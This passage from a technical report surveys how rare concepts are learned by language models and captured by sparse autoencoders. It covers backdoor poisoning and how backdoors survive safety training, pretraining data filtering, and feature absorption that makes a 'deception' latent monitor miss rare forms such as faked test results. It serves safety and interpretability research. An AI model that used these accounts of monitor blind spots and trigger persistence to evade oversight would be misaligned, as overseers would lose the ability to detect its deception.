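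Most dangerous knowledge lacks this advantage. The steps of a synthesis are many separate facts, and learning each one helps a model predict only a few tokens in a few documents.

#### Distinctiveness

A model also has to learn which part of the input predicts the unusual output. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 lists of numbers requested by a user called Michael. The lists were written by another copy of the same model, which had been instructed to answer everything in German. They contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can learn such a trait from another copy's output.

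These lists had a stronger effect when they were diluted with ordinary ones. The model never answered in German when it was trained on these lists alone. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users, it answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of those that didn't. Extra training steps did not explain the change, because training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with no ordinary ones, produced German answers at most 4 percent of the time.

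Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts the trait as 5a when the task is to continue a list, plus b when the name Michael appears. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus 100(a² + b²). If the training data contains only Michael's lists, the two cues always occur together. The task cue is five times as strong, so increasing a reduces the error with a smaller penalty than increasing b, and b ends up at about 0.04 however many lists there are. On an unrelated question from Michael, only b contributes to the prediction, so the trait barely shows.

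Ordinary lists include the task without the trait, which pushes a towards zero and leaves the name to account for the difference. With n of Michael's lists, b approaches n/(n + 100) as the number of ordinary lists grows. This limit is 0.98 for 5,000 of Michael's lists but only 0.17 for 20, so contrast helps only if there are enough unusual examples. The experiments also showed that a minimum number was necessary.

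The effect also appeared when models were not copying one another. Mixing examples of cheating on tasks with clean ones raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent, but only under the system prompt that accompanied the cheating examples. A simple cue also helped with ordinary facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk-text experiment, starting every useful passage with a special token reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token made the biographies easier to tell apart from the junk without making them more frequent.

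A backdoor trigger is especially easy to learn because it is one association with a fixed cue and a large effect on the text that follows. But mentions of a dangerous chemical vary in wording and resemble mentions of many harmless ones. The 250-document result shows that a tiny share of the data is enough for some concepts, but not that a model will learn every fact that appears in 250 documents.

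### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If models need a minimum amount of text to learn a dangerous fact, removing most of that text should prevent them from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a list of keywords to flag training documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. They then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

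The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, possibly because such questions allow informed guessing. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general abilities.

A low score could also mean that a model has stored the knowledge but doesn't use it, so the team tried to bring the knowledge back. They trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, and the filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by other methods. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text was a better test of whether the knowledge was stored. It quickly restored the knowledge in models that had learned the material and then undergone "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles the activations for harmful topics, but not in the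 filtered models. Text without the relevant facts can restore access to stored knowledge but can't supply missing knowledge, so the difference is good evidence that the filtered models had not learned the facts.

The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked only the facts and had the general vocabulary and reasoning needed to use them.

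The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removes whole documents, including a great deal of harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained on filtered text predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. The gap suggests that a good deal of medical knowledge comes from short passages in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2 as a precedent, because it picked up some French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

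Both methods became more effective as the models grew. This is compatible with the finding that larger models can learn rarer facts, because the comparison is with an unfiltered model of the same size. That model also learns more as it grows, so a filtered model can improve and still fall further behind it.

Filtering works less well for tendencies than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that models trained on text without toxic or harmful content are sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes only from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular ones. The toxicity experiments fit this explanation, because a model trained on filtered web text still represented toxic language, only less clearly. Deception is likely to be similar,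 since no practical filter could remove every lie from human writing.

### Is harm still rare after safety training?

The frequencies discussed so far come mostly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train models to refuse dangerous requests by using many examples of such requests with suitable replies. This raises the model frequency of some safety-critical concepts but leaves others as rare as before.

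Suppose a developer uses 100,000 such examples, spread evenly over 20 kinds of harm. Each kind of harm then has 5,000 examples, and all 100,000 are examples of "a request that I should refuse." That general concept is no longer rare, and it is distinctive because the model also sees ordinary requests with helpful answers. If the result for triggers also holds for kinds of harm, even a kind with a few hundred examples might be well represented.

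Safety training teaches a model much less about the details of each danger than about dangerous requests in general. A refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't contain the recipe, so training on it doesn't give the model another example of that recipe. A model may therefore represent dangerous requests clearly but the particular danger poorly.

Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions after filtering had removed most of their medical knowledge. These models learned the refusals better than an unfiltered model did, which suggests that recognising a medical question requires much less knowledge than answering it.

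Safety training has the least effect on concepts that its examples leave out. Developers can't include a backdoor trigger they don't know about. They can include requests for help with fraud, but these teach the model about deception by its users. To include examples of the model's own lies, someone must first have caught it lying. Safety training also doesn't increase how often harm appears in the data used to train sparse autoencoders, unless researchers add safety training conversations to that data.

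### What happens when later training competes?

Each stage of training can also damage what an earlier stage stored. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a feature can be damaged. Its vector can turn towards those of other features, which increases interference. The vector can also shrink until it disappears, or it can stay distinct while later layers stop reading it correctly. In the last case the model fails at the task, but a newly trained probe would still find the feature, and retraining the readout would restore the ability.

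To find out when features are at risk, they analysed a small model with one layer of feature vectors wᵢ and one readout v. During training on a new task, a step of gradient descent changes the vector of feature i on average by

step size × (βᵢ − Σⱼ (v·wⱼ)sᵢⱼ) v

Here βᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the correct output in the new task, and sᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j are active together. If feature i never occurs in the new data, βᵢ and every sᵢⱼ are zero, and its vector doesn't move. The damage is greatest when the feature appears but predicts the opposite of what it did before.

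This is a concern for backdoors, since safety training that never includes the trigger does not directly change the trigger's vector. A dangerous concept that appears in many refusals is more likely to change, because the new task uses it differently.

Weight decay can still shrink an unused vector. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step shortens it by one part in a million, so 10,000 steps of fine-tuning remove only about 1 percent of its length. Pretraining uses larger step sizes and longer runs. With a step size of 0.0002 and the same decay setting, an unused vector would keep only about 14 percent of its length after 100,000 steps. Real feature vectors may not shrink at these rates, because they depend on weights that many features share. Masip and colleagues expect fading to be worse in deep networks, since a change in any earlier layer can weaken the feature.

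Overlap alone poorly predicts what a network will forget. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a series of artificial tasks, with some old examples mixed in, and tracked every feature. The features that faded fastest had both short vectors and heavy overlap with others. Features with long vectors survived even when they overlapped heavily, and features became more stable as time passed since they first appeared in training. Making all the features sparser increased their overlap but also tended to lengthen their vectors, so sparsity did not inevitably lead to forgetting. The experiment did not test one rare feature among common ones. If few examples leave a feature with a short vector, as the earlier toy models suggest, a rare concept from pretraining would be among the first to fade.

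Only one of these studies followed a rare item through later training in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* taught the 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. In each version, the backdoor worked almost every time at the start, then weakened slowly at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been distributed. The paper did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and it describes earlier findings on that point as inconclusive.

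## How common must a concept be before a sparse autoencoder gives it a latent?

Researchers can miss a rare concept that a language model has learned if their sparse autoencoder has no latent for it. The autoencoder has a limited number of latents, and common concepts are more likely to get one, just as they are more likely to get room in the network. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that still fired.

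### Why the loss favours common concepts

Take a concept that is present in a share p of the data and adds a value f along its own direction in the activations. If no latent covers that direction, the reconstruction misses f whenever the concept is present, which adds p·f² to the average loss. Now suppose a latent points in that direction and fires with strength z when the concept is present. The loss from this concept becomes

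p·[(f − z)² + λz]

where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The loss is lowest at z = f − λ/2, and the latent then reduces it by

p·(f − λ/2)²

A concept's frequency affects how large this saving is, but not whether there is one. If latents were unlimited, even a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would get one, as long as f exceeded λ/2. With only N latents, loss is lowest when they go to the N uses that save the most. When concepts are about equally strong, those uses are the most common concepts.

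A rare concept also competes for latents with finer versions of common concepts. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 percent of tokens, and its latent leaves 1 percent of its squared value unexplained because the concept has several variants. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a second latent that captured this remainder would reduce the loss as much as a latent for a new concept that occurs once in ten thousand tokens. Templeton and colleagues found both kinds of extra latent in wider dictionaries. A single latent for San Francisco in their narrowest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the widest. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the narrowest.

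Rarity also slows learning, as it did for associations in a weight matrix. A latent gets no gradient from examples on which it doesn't fire, so its average gradient is proportional to how often it fires. A dictionary can therefore lack a rare concept because it has too few latents, or because training stopped before any latent learned the concept.

### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested three dictionaries trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. An explanation that included "especially Richard Feynman" would have narrowly qualified, while "Mid-20th century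 physicists such as Richard Feynman" would have been too broad.

The team used between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other common meanings and a wide range of frequencies. They estimated each word's frequency by searching for it in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. This method overcounted a few words, such as "lead".

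Elements with many mentions in the text almost always had a latent, while those with few or no mentions did not. In between, the chance of having a latent rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve. The frequency at which this chance passed 50 percent was similar in all four categories. In every dictionary, it was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, as the table shows.

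| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | One divided by the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | About 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

After the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves nearly coincided. The team tentatively suggests that Zipf's law may explain this. If the concept of rank r occurs with frequency c/r, the rarest concept in a dictionary that covers the N most common ones has frequency c/N, so the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of alive latents.

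By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. If 65 percent of latents died, as in the widest dictionary, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. Templeton and colleagues add that if each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, or 2,500 tokens per latent. At the same ratio, a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens. Computation grows with the product of latents and tokens, so training would take almost 4,000 times as much as it did for the 16-million-latent dictionary.

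A wider dictionary may also have less reliable latents. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries for two image models using pairs of images that differed in one annotated concept. In larger dictionaries, groups of latents matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably when the concept was added or removed. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but these may be too small to give very rare concepts a latent.

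#### What the threshold leaves open

Templeton and colleagues caution that they couldn't separate model frequency from dictionary frequency, so a rare element might have lacked a latent because Claude barely represented it. The missing London boroughs are better evidence of a gap in the dictionary, because Claude could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The team does not report a similar check of Claude's knowledge of the several hundred concepts behind the threshold.

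Several latents in combination may also identify a concept that has no latent of its own, as in the earlier New York City example. The threshold therefore applies only to dedicated latents.

The test could also miss a latent that existed, because it counted a concept as absent if its latent was outside the top five on that token or had a vague explanation. All of the concepts also had one-word names. There is no single word to count for "the model is hiding its reasoning", so it's unclear how frequent such a concept is or whether the same rule applies to it. A backdoor trigger that never occurs in the dictionary's training text has a frequency of zero, so by this rule no dictionary would be wide enough to give it a latent.

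### Latents that never fire

Dead latents raise the threshold. If every latent in the widest dictionary had been alive, the rule would give a threshold of about 1 in 34 million instead of 1 in 12 million. Once a latent's weights and bias keep it from firing on any input, it usually stays dead because the main loss gives it no gradient to revive it.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents died if they did nothing to prevent it. To keep more alive, they set the encoder's initial weights equal to the decoder's, so that each latent at first responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They also added a second loss, which trains the dead latents with the strongest inputs to reconstruct the error the other latents leave. With both remedies, only 7 percent of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead. About 15 million were alive, more than in the Claude dictionary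 that has twice as many latents in total.

The count of dead latents is unreliable for rare concepts. Both teams call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. But a latent that fires at random about once in 12 million tokens has a 43 percent chance of not firing in that span, and one that fires once in a billion tokens has a 99 percent chance. Mentions of a rare subject also cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps more likely. A researcher who removes the "dead" latents from a very wide dictionary might therefore remove latents for some of the rare concepts that the extra width was meant to capture.

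### A test with known features

Nobody has a full list of Claude's features, so if a sparse autoencoder has no latent for a concept, Claude may simply lack that feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Some are correlated, and most belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Each feature is active in between 0.05 and 40 percent of samples. Every feature has a direction of length one and an average strength between 4 and 5 when active, so the activations represent rare features nearly as strongly as common ones, and a missing latent for a rare feature is a failure of the autoencoder.

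Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The best dictionaries averaged about 0.88 across their latents. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features scored 0.974, so a linear readout could recover most of the information.

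In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) uses these data to test other benchmarks and assumes that such a dictionary learns the 4,096 most common features. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead gave each dictionary 16,384 latents, one for every feature, and measured how well it detected the rarest quarter of the features.

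| Type of dictionary | Dead latents | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 8,092 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Standard ReLU | 149 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Matching Pursuit | 2 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | Fewer than 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 367 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 504 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
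| Matryoshka, modified | 495 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The standard type uses the encoder and penalty described at the start of this report's account of dictionaries. JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each latent, BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Matching Pursuit selects one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next. BeFOND is Vafaii and colleagues' own method. The modified versions use measures against dead latents, a falling learning rate and different sparsity settings. The figures for these three come from single runs, and the rest are averages of three runs.

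All four unmodified dictionaries with ordinary encoders did worse on the rarest features than on average, although they had enough latents and the network stored the features well. Low dictionary frequency can therefore cause a dictionary to miss a feature that the network stores well. This partly answers the caution about Claude, but it doesn't establish that low dictionary frequency was the cause there.

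The modified dictionaries recovered much of what the originals missed. For Matryoshka, the score on the rarest quarter more than doubled. A large part of the apparent disadvantage of rare concepts in this test therefore came from training methods that let latents die. But keeping latents alive isn't enough by itself, since the standard ReLU dictionary had only 149 dead latents out of 16,384 and still scored 0.52.

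The rarest features here are also far more common than the concepts at the threshold in Claude. They occur once in 2,000 samples, so they appear about 100,000 times in the 200 million samples that most of these dictionaries trained on.

### Removing the frequency factor

Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND partly to remove the effect of frequency on learning. For a single isolated feature, let e be the difference between the latent's current direction and the best one, and let ρ be the feature's frequency. Under ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, learning slows in proportion to rarity, and the error shrinks as

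e(t) = e(0)·exp(−ηρt)

BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities the model assigns to data. For this isolated feature, this amounts to dividing the gradient by ρ, so the error shrinks as exp(−ηt) regardless of the feature's frequency.

Their theorem extends this to many features that may be active together. It replaces ρ with a matrix E, whose diagonal entries are the frequencies of each latent and whose other entries record how often two latents are active together. With ordinary gradients, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least ρ_max/ρ_min times as long as the fastest to shrink its error by the same fraction, where ρ_max and ρ_min are the frequencies of the most and least common latents. If the frequencies of K latents follow Zipf's law with exponent α, the slowest part takes at least K^α times as long. With the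 natural gradient, every part learns at the same rate.

In the synthetic data, the most common feature is 800 times as frequent as the rarest, so ordinary gradient descent should learn the slowest part at least 800 times more slowly than the fastest. Most sparse autoencoders use Adam, which reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it. Under a further approximation, Vafaii and colleagues prove that the ratio of learning speeds with Adam is at least the square root of the ratio of frequencies, or about 28 here. For a concept that occurs in a tenth of tokens and one that occurs once in ten million, the ratio of learning speeds would be at least 1,000.

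The theorem describes one update on a fixed batch. It treats the latents active on each example as fixed, and it requires the model's expected pattern of activity to match the observed one. So it explains how quickly a latent improves once it responds to a rare feature, but not how it comes to respond to that feature. The batch must also contain the feature, because rescaling the gradient can't make up for missing examples. In the main experiment, each batch had 2,048 samples, so even the rarest feature appeared about once per batch. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would be absent from more than 99 percent of batches of that size.

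#### Was frequency the cause?

BeFOND has a different learning rule from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and it also has no encoder. An ordinary encoder decides whether a latent fires from a single projection of the activation. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when feature directions overlap, no such projection can generally give the exact probability that a feature is present. In their example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn. If the roof is clearly wet too, rain becomes more likely, and the exact probability that the sprinkler was on falls from 0.29 to 0.03, although the lawn is no drier. BeFOND instead adjusts all the latents repeatedly, so that evidence for one reduces the activity of others that overlap with it.

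To isolate the effect of the learning rule, the team compared the full method with two versions that learned the dictionary with ordinary gradients. After 1,000 updates, the full method scored 0.28 on the rarest quarter of features, higher than either alternative scored after 100,000. This is the most direct evidence that dividing out frequency helps, but the team tuned each version separately, with different learning rates and limits on the latents, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that division.

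Matching Pursuit also weakens the case for frequency as the main cause. Its learning rule doesn't divide out frequency, yet it detected the rarest quarter of features slightly better than the average feature. It re-examines the activation after selecting each latent, and BeFOND does something similar. With enough latents and tens of thousands of examples of each feature, a better way of choosing which latents fire may remove most of the disadvantage of being rare. But it probably has to be part of training. Vafaii and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which applying a better selection method to a dictionary already learned with an ordinary encoder failed to close the gap.

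On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents. The best single latent's accuracy at classifying text, averaged over 113 tasks, rose from 77.1 to 78.9 percent. BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries gained only about 0.6 percentage points over the same range. Chanin found that repeating this test on the same dictionary changes the score very little, so BeFOND's 1.5-point lead at the largest width is probably not noise in the test.

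The tasks still cover only concepts for which researchers have labelled examples, and a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about 50 times in the 50 million training tokens. The experiment therefore gives little information about concepts near or below the threshold in Claude. Training BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

### The part that dictionaries leave unexplained

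No dictionary reconstructs a large model's activations perfectly. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues found that the error on GPT-4 fell as they used more compute for training, but a curve that levelled off at about 9 percent of the variance fitted the results much better than one that fell to zero. They suggest that the remainder may include noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture.

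The missing part affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Setting them to zero harms the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Neither figure shows whether predictions about rare subjects suffered most.

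Rare concepts could account for much of the unexplained variance. Suppose the frequencies of a billion concepts follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1. The 12 million most common would make up about 79 percent of all occurrences, and the other 988 million the remaining 21 percent. If all concepts are about equally strong, a dictionary that covered only the first 12 million would leave a sizeable share of the variance unexplained, even though each missing concept contributed almost nothing. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many concepts a model represents or how frequent most of them are.

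Explained variance cannot show whether a sparse autoencoder has a latent for a particular rare concept. If a concept occurs once in ten million tokens and accounts for 1/300 of the variance where it occurs, it accounts for about 0.00000003 percent of the total variance, so adding or removing its latent would not visibly change the score.

A dictionary can explain more of the variance and have worse latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the synthetic features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit dictionaries with 4,096 latents explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They conclude that the method was exploiting chance overlaps between directions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real language model, Pythia-160M. With about 32 latents active at a time, Matching Pursuit explained 96 percent of the variance, while four other types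 of dictionary explained 84 to 91 percent. But its latents agreed least between training runs, with an average match of 0.51, compared with 0.67 to 0.82 for the others.

### Would a second dictionary contain the same latents?

Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ greatly if they start from different random weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that two such dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model shared only about 30 percent of their latents. One dictionary might therefore have a latent for a rare concept while an equally good one does not.

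Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, three for each setting, each from a different random start. They called a latent stable if each of the other two dictionaries had a latent whose direction matched its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. After a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of latents were stable when the dictionary used 64 latents per token, 56 percent when it used 128, and only about 3 percent when it used 256. At that last setting, 69 percent of latents never fired in the evaluation text, but only about 16 percent of the rest were stable.

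They then tried to predict stability from a single dictionary. The best predictor was what they call neighbor crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They measured predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Crowding alone scored 0.816, while how often a latent fired scored 0.610. Using both gave 0.818, so frequency added almost nothing beyond crowding.

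This doesn't show that rare latents are as stable as common ones. The prediction test excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once in 13,000, so it didn't cover latents for concepts anywhere near as rare as one in a million. Longer training made latents more stable. Among those that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens to 76 percent after a billion. A latent trained on few examples of its concept might resemble one from early in training, but they did not test that.

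Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They had reasoned that a dense region offers many ways to place directions, while every dictionary would have to find an isolated one. Two checks count against the possibility that crowded latents seemed stable just because some direction in the other dictionary happened to lie nearby. When the team randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserves its internal crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding predicted matches no better than chance. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, whereas second-best matches did not. The team suggests that crowded regions contain important concepts that training finds every time, and that many isolated latents are accidents of the starting weights.

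An auditor who finds an isolated latent that seems to represent a rare danger can't tell from its position whether it is such an accident. A good score on a standard test may not rule that out, because Shi and colleagues cite evidence that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Finding the same latent in a second dictionary would be stronger evidence that it isn't an accident, but failing to find it would not show that the network lacks the concept.

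#### Crowded latents and crowded networks

Lim and colleagues' measure describes how latents are arranged in a dictionary, which depends partly on how many latents the researchers chose to train. Their result therefore doesn't show that crowding in a network protects its features. The narrowest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco latent and the widest had eleven related latents in its place, so that region of the dictionary became more crowded without any change in the network.

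One kind of crowding can increase while the other decreases. If a network has so little room that it merges two poisons into one direction, a dictionary may need only one latent for both, and that latent could be quite isolated. If the network instead represents a popular subject in detail, the dictionary may use dozens of latents with similar directions for it. The dictionary is most likely to split common subjects this way, because splitting them further lowers the loss more than adding a latent for a rare concept does.

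Interference in the network also depends on which features are active together and on whether their overlaps are positive or negative. Neighbor crowding ignores how often latents fire together, and it mostly measures positive overlaps because it uses the nearest neighbors. Researchers would need to know the network's own feature directions to test whether crowding in the network makes a latent less stable. These directions are unknown for Pythia and Claude, but SynthSAEBench provides them. Its settings also let researchers change the number of dimensions while keeping the features and their frequencies fixed.

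## Can a dictionary contain a concept and still fail to flag it?

A concept can have its own latent that still fails to fire in some cases where the concept is present. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a "deception" latent fires would miss those cases, even if the language model represented them clearly and the latent worked on every other example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that ordinary training produces such gaps, and named the effect feature absorption.

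Absorption can occur when one concept is a special case of another. For example, every labrador is a dog, so the labrador feature is present only when the dog feature is too. If both features have latents, the labrador latent can take over the dog latent's contribution on labradors, and the dog latent then stops firing on them.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let w₁ be the direction of the general feature and w₂ the direction of the specific one. Both have length one, they are perpendicular, and each feature has the value 1 when present. The activation is w₁ when only the general feature is present and w₁ + w₂ when both are. Now take two latents without offsets, where a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

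u₁ = w₁ − δw₂, d₁ = w₁

u₂ = w₂, d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

At δ = 0, each latent detects and rebuilds its own feature. When only the general feature is present, the first latent fires with strength 1 and the second is silent, whatever δ is. When both are present, the first fires with strength 1 − δ and the second with strength 1, which gives

ĥ = (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the two latents together fire less as δ rises. If the general feature occurs with frequency p and the specific one with frequency q, their average total strength is

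p + q(1 − δ)

The sparsity penalty is proportional to this total, so it is lowest at δ = 1. At that value, the general latent does not activate whenever the specific feature is present, and the specific latent reconstructs both directions by itself.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one family of dictionaries and includes no penalty for the longer vector d₂. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet includes one. With that loss, absorption still lowers the penalty on inputs with both features, but from 2 to √2 instead of to 1.

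Training also produced this solution. In a toy model with four features, the general feature occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the specific one in 5 percent, always together with the general one. The dictionary learned full absorption between these two and represented the other two correctly. When all four features were independent, it learned all of them correctly. Absorption also appeared in dictionaries that have no sparsity penalty but allow only a fixed number of active latents, since using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

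Absorption was partial when the data was less tidy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent fired at about two thirds of its normal strength on inputs with both. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at about a fifth of its normal strength on typical inputs with both features, and not at all on some inputs where the general feature was weaker. A monitor with a fixed cut-off could miss these cases too.

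### The first-letter tests

To test a real language model, the same team chose a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They then looked for matching latents in dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that model. None of these dictionaries detected first letters as well as the probes did.

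One latent appeared to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on the word "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

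Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When the team first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the general "starts with S" feature, which the dictionary had stored under "short".

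To measure how common this was, the team counted a word as absorbed if the probe was right, none of the letter's main latents fired, and one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including their own dictionaries for two other models. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35 percent of the words that the probes classified correctly. The count may be too low because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. But it also depends on hand-picked thresholds, and nobody has estimated how often it counts a word wrongly.

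### A gap that rarity hides

Suppose that deception appears once in 1,000 tokens and has a latent that at first detects every case. Faking test results, one form of deception, appears once in 100,000 tokens and has its own latent. A million tokens then contain 1,000 cases of deception, ten of which are faked test results. If the specific latent fully absorbs those ten, the general latent fires only on the other 990. Its recall, the share of real cases that it detects, is 99 percent for deception overall and zero for faked test results.

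In general, if the absorbed forms don't overlap and have frequencies q₁, q₂ and so on, the general latent's recall is

1 − (q₁ + q₂ + …)/p

The rarer an absorbed form is, the less it lowers overall recall and the harder it is to notice. An auditor who tests the latent on 100 naturally occurring cases of deception has a 37 percent chance of drawing no faked test results. The auditor needs about 300 cases for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one. If faked test results appeared only once in 10 million tokens, overall recall would be 99.99 percent, and the auditor would need about 30,000 cases.

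Rarity also slows absorption during training, because full absorption lowers the loss by only λq. If a latent for a very rare form appears late, absorption may still be incomplete when training ends. But in the setting of the proof, nothing offsets this reduction in loss, so full absorption minimizes the loss however small q is.

A specific form of a concept can absorb the general latent's activations only if it has a latent of its own. By the frequency rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 10,000 alive latents would probably have one for deception in general but none for faked test results. The general latent would then fire on faked test results, because the general feature is present and training has not taught the encoder to subtract the specific one. A dictionary with a million latents would probably have a latent for faked test results, and the general latent's recall on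 them could fall from 100 percent to zero. Researchers who widen a dictionary to find rare forms of deception may therefore create gaps in a monitor that uses the general latent. The new latent still detects faked test results, but the monitor has to include it, and its label may mention only test results, not deception.

Many small gaps can add up to a large loss of recall. Suppose deception consists of 10,000 forms whose frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, and the general deception latent never fires on a form that has its own latent, because that latent absorbs it fully. With a million alive latents, about 100 forms would have their own, and the general latent's recall would be about 47 percent. With 12 million, about 1,200 forms would, and recall would be about 21 percent. This is a worst case, since many latents in real dictionaries absorb only partly or not at all.

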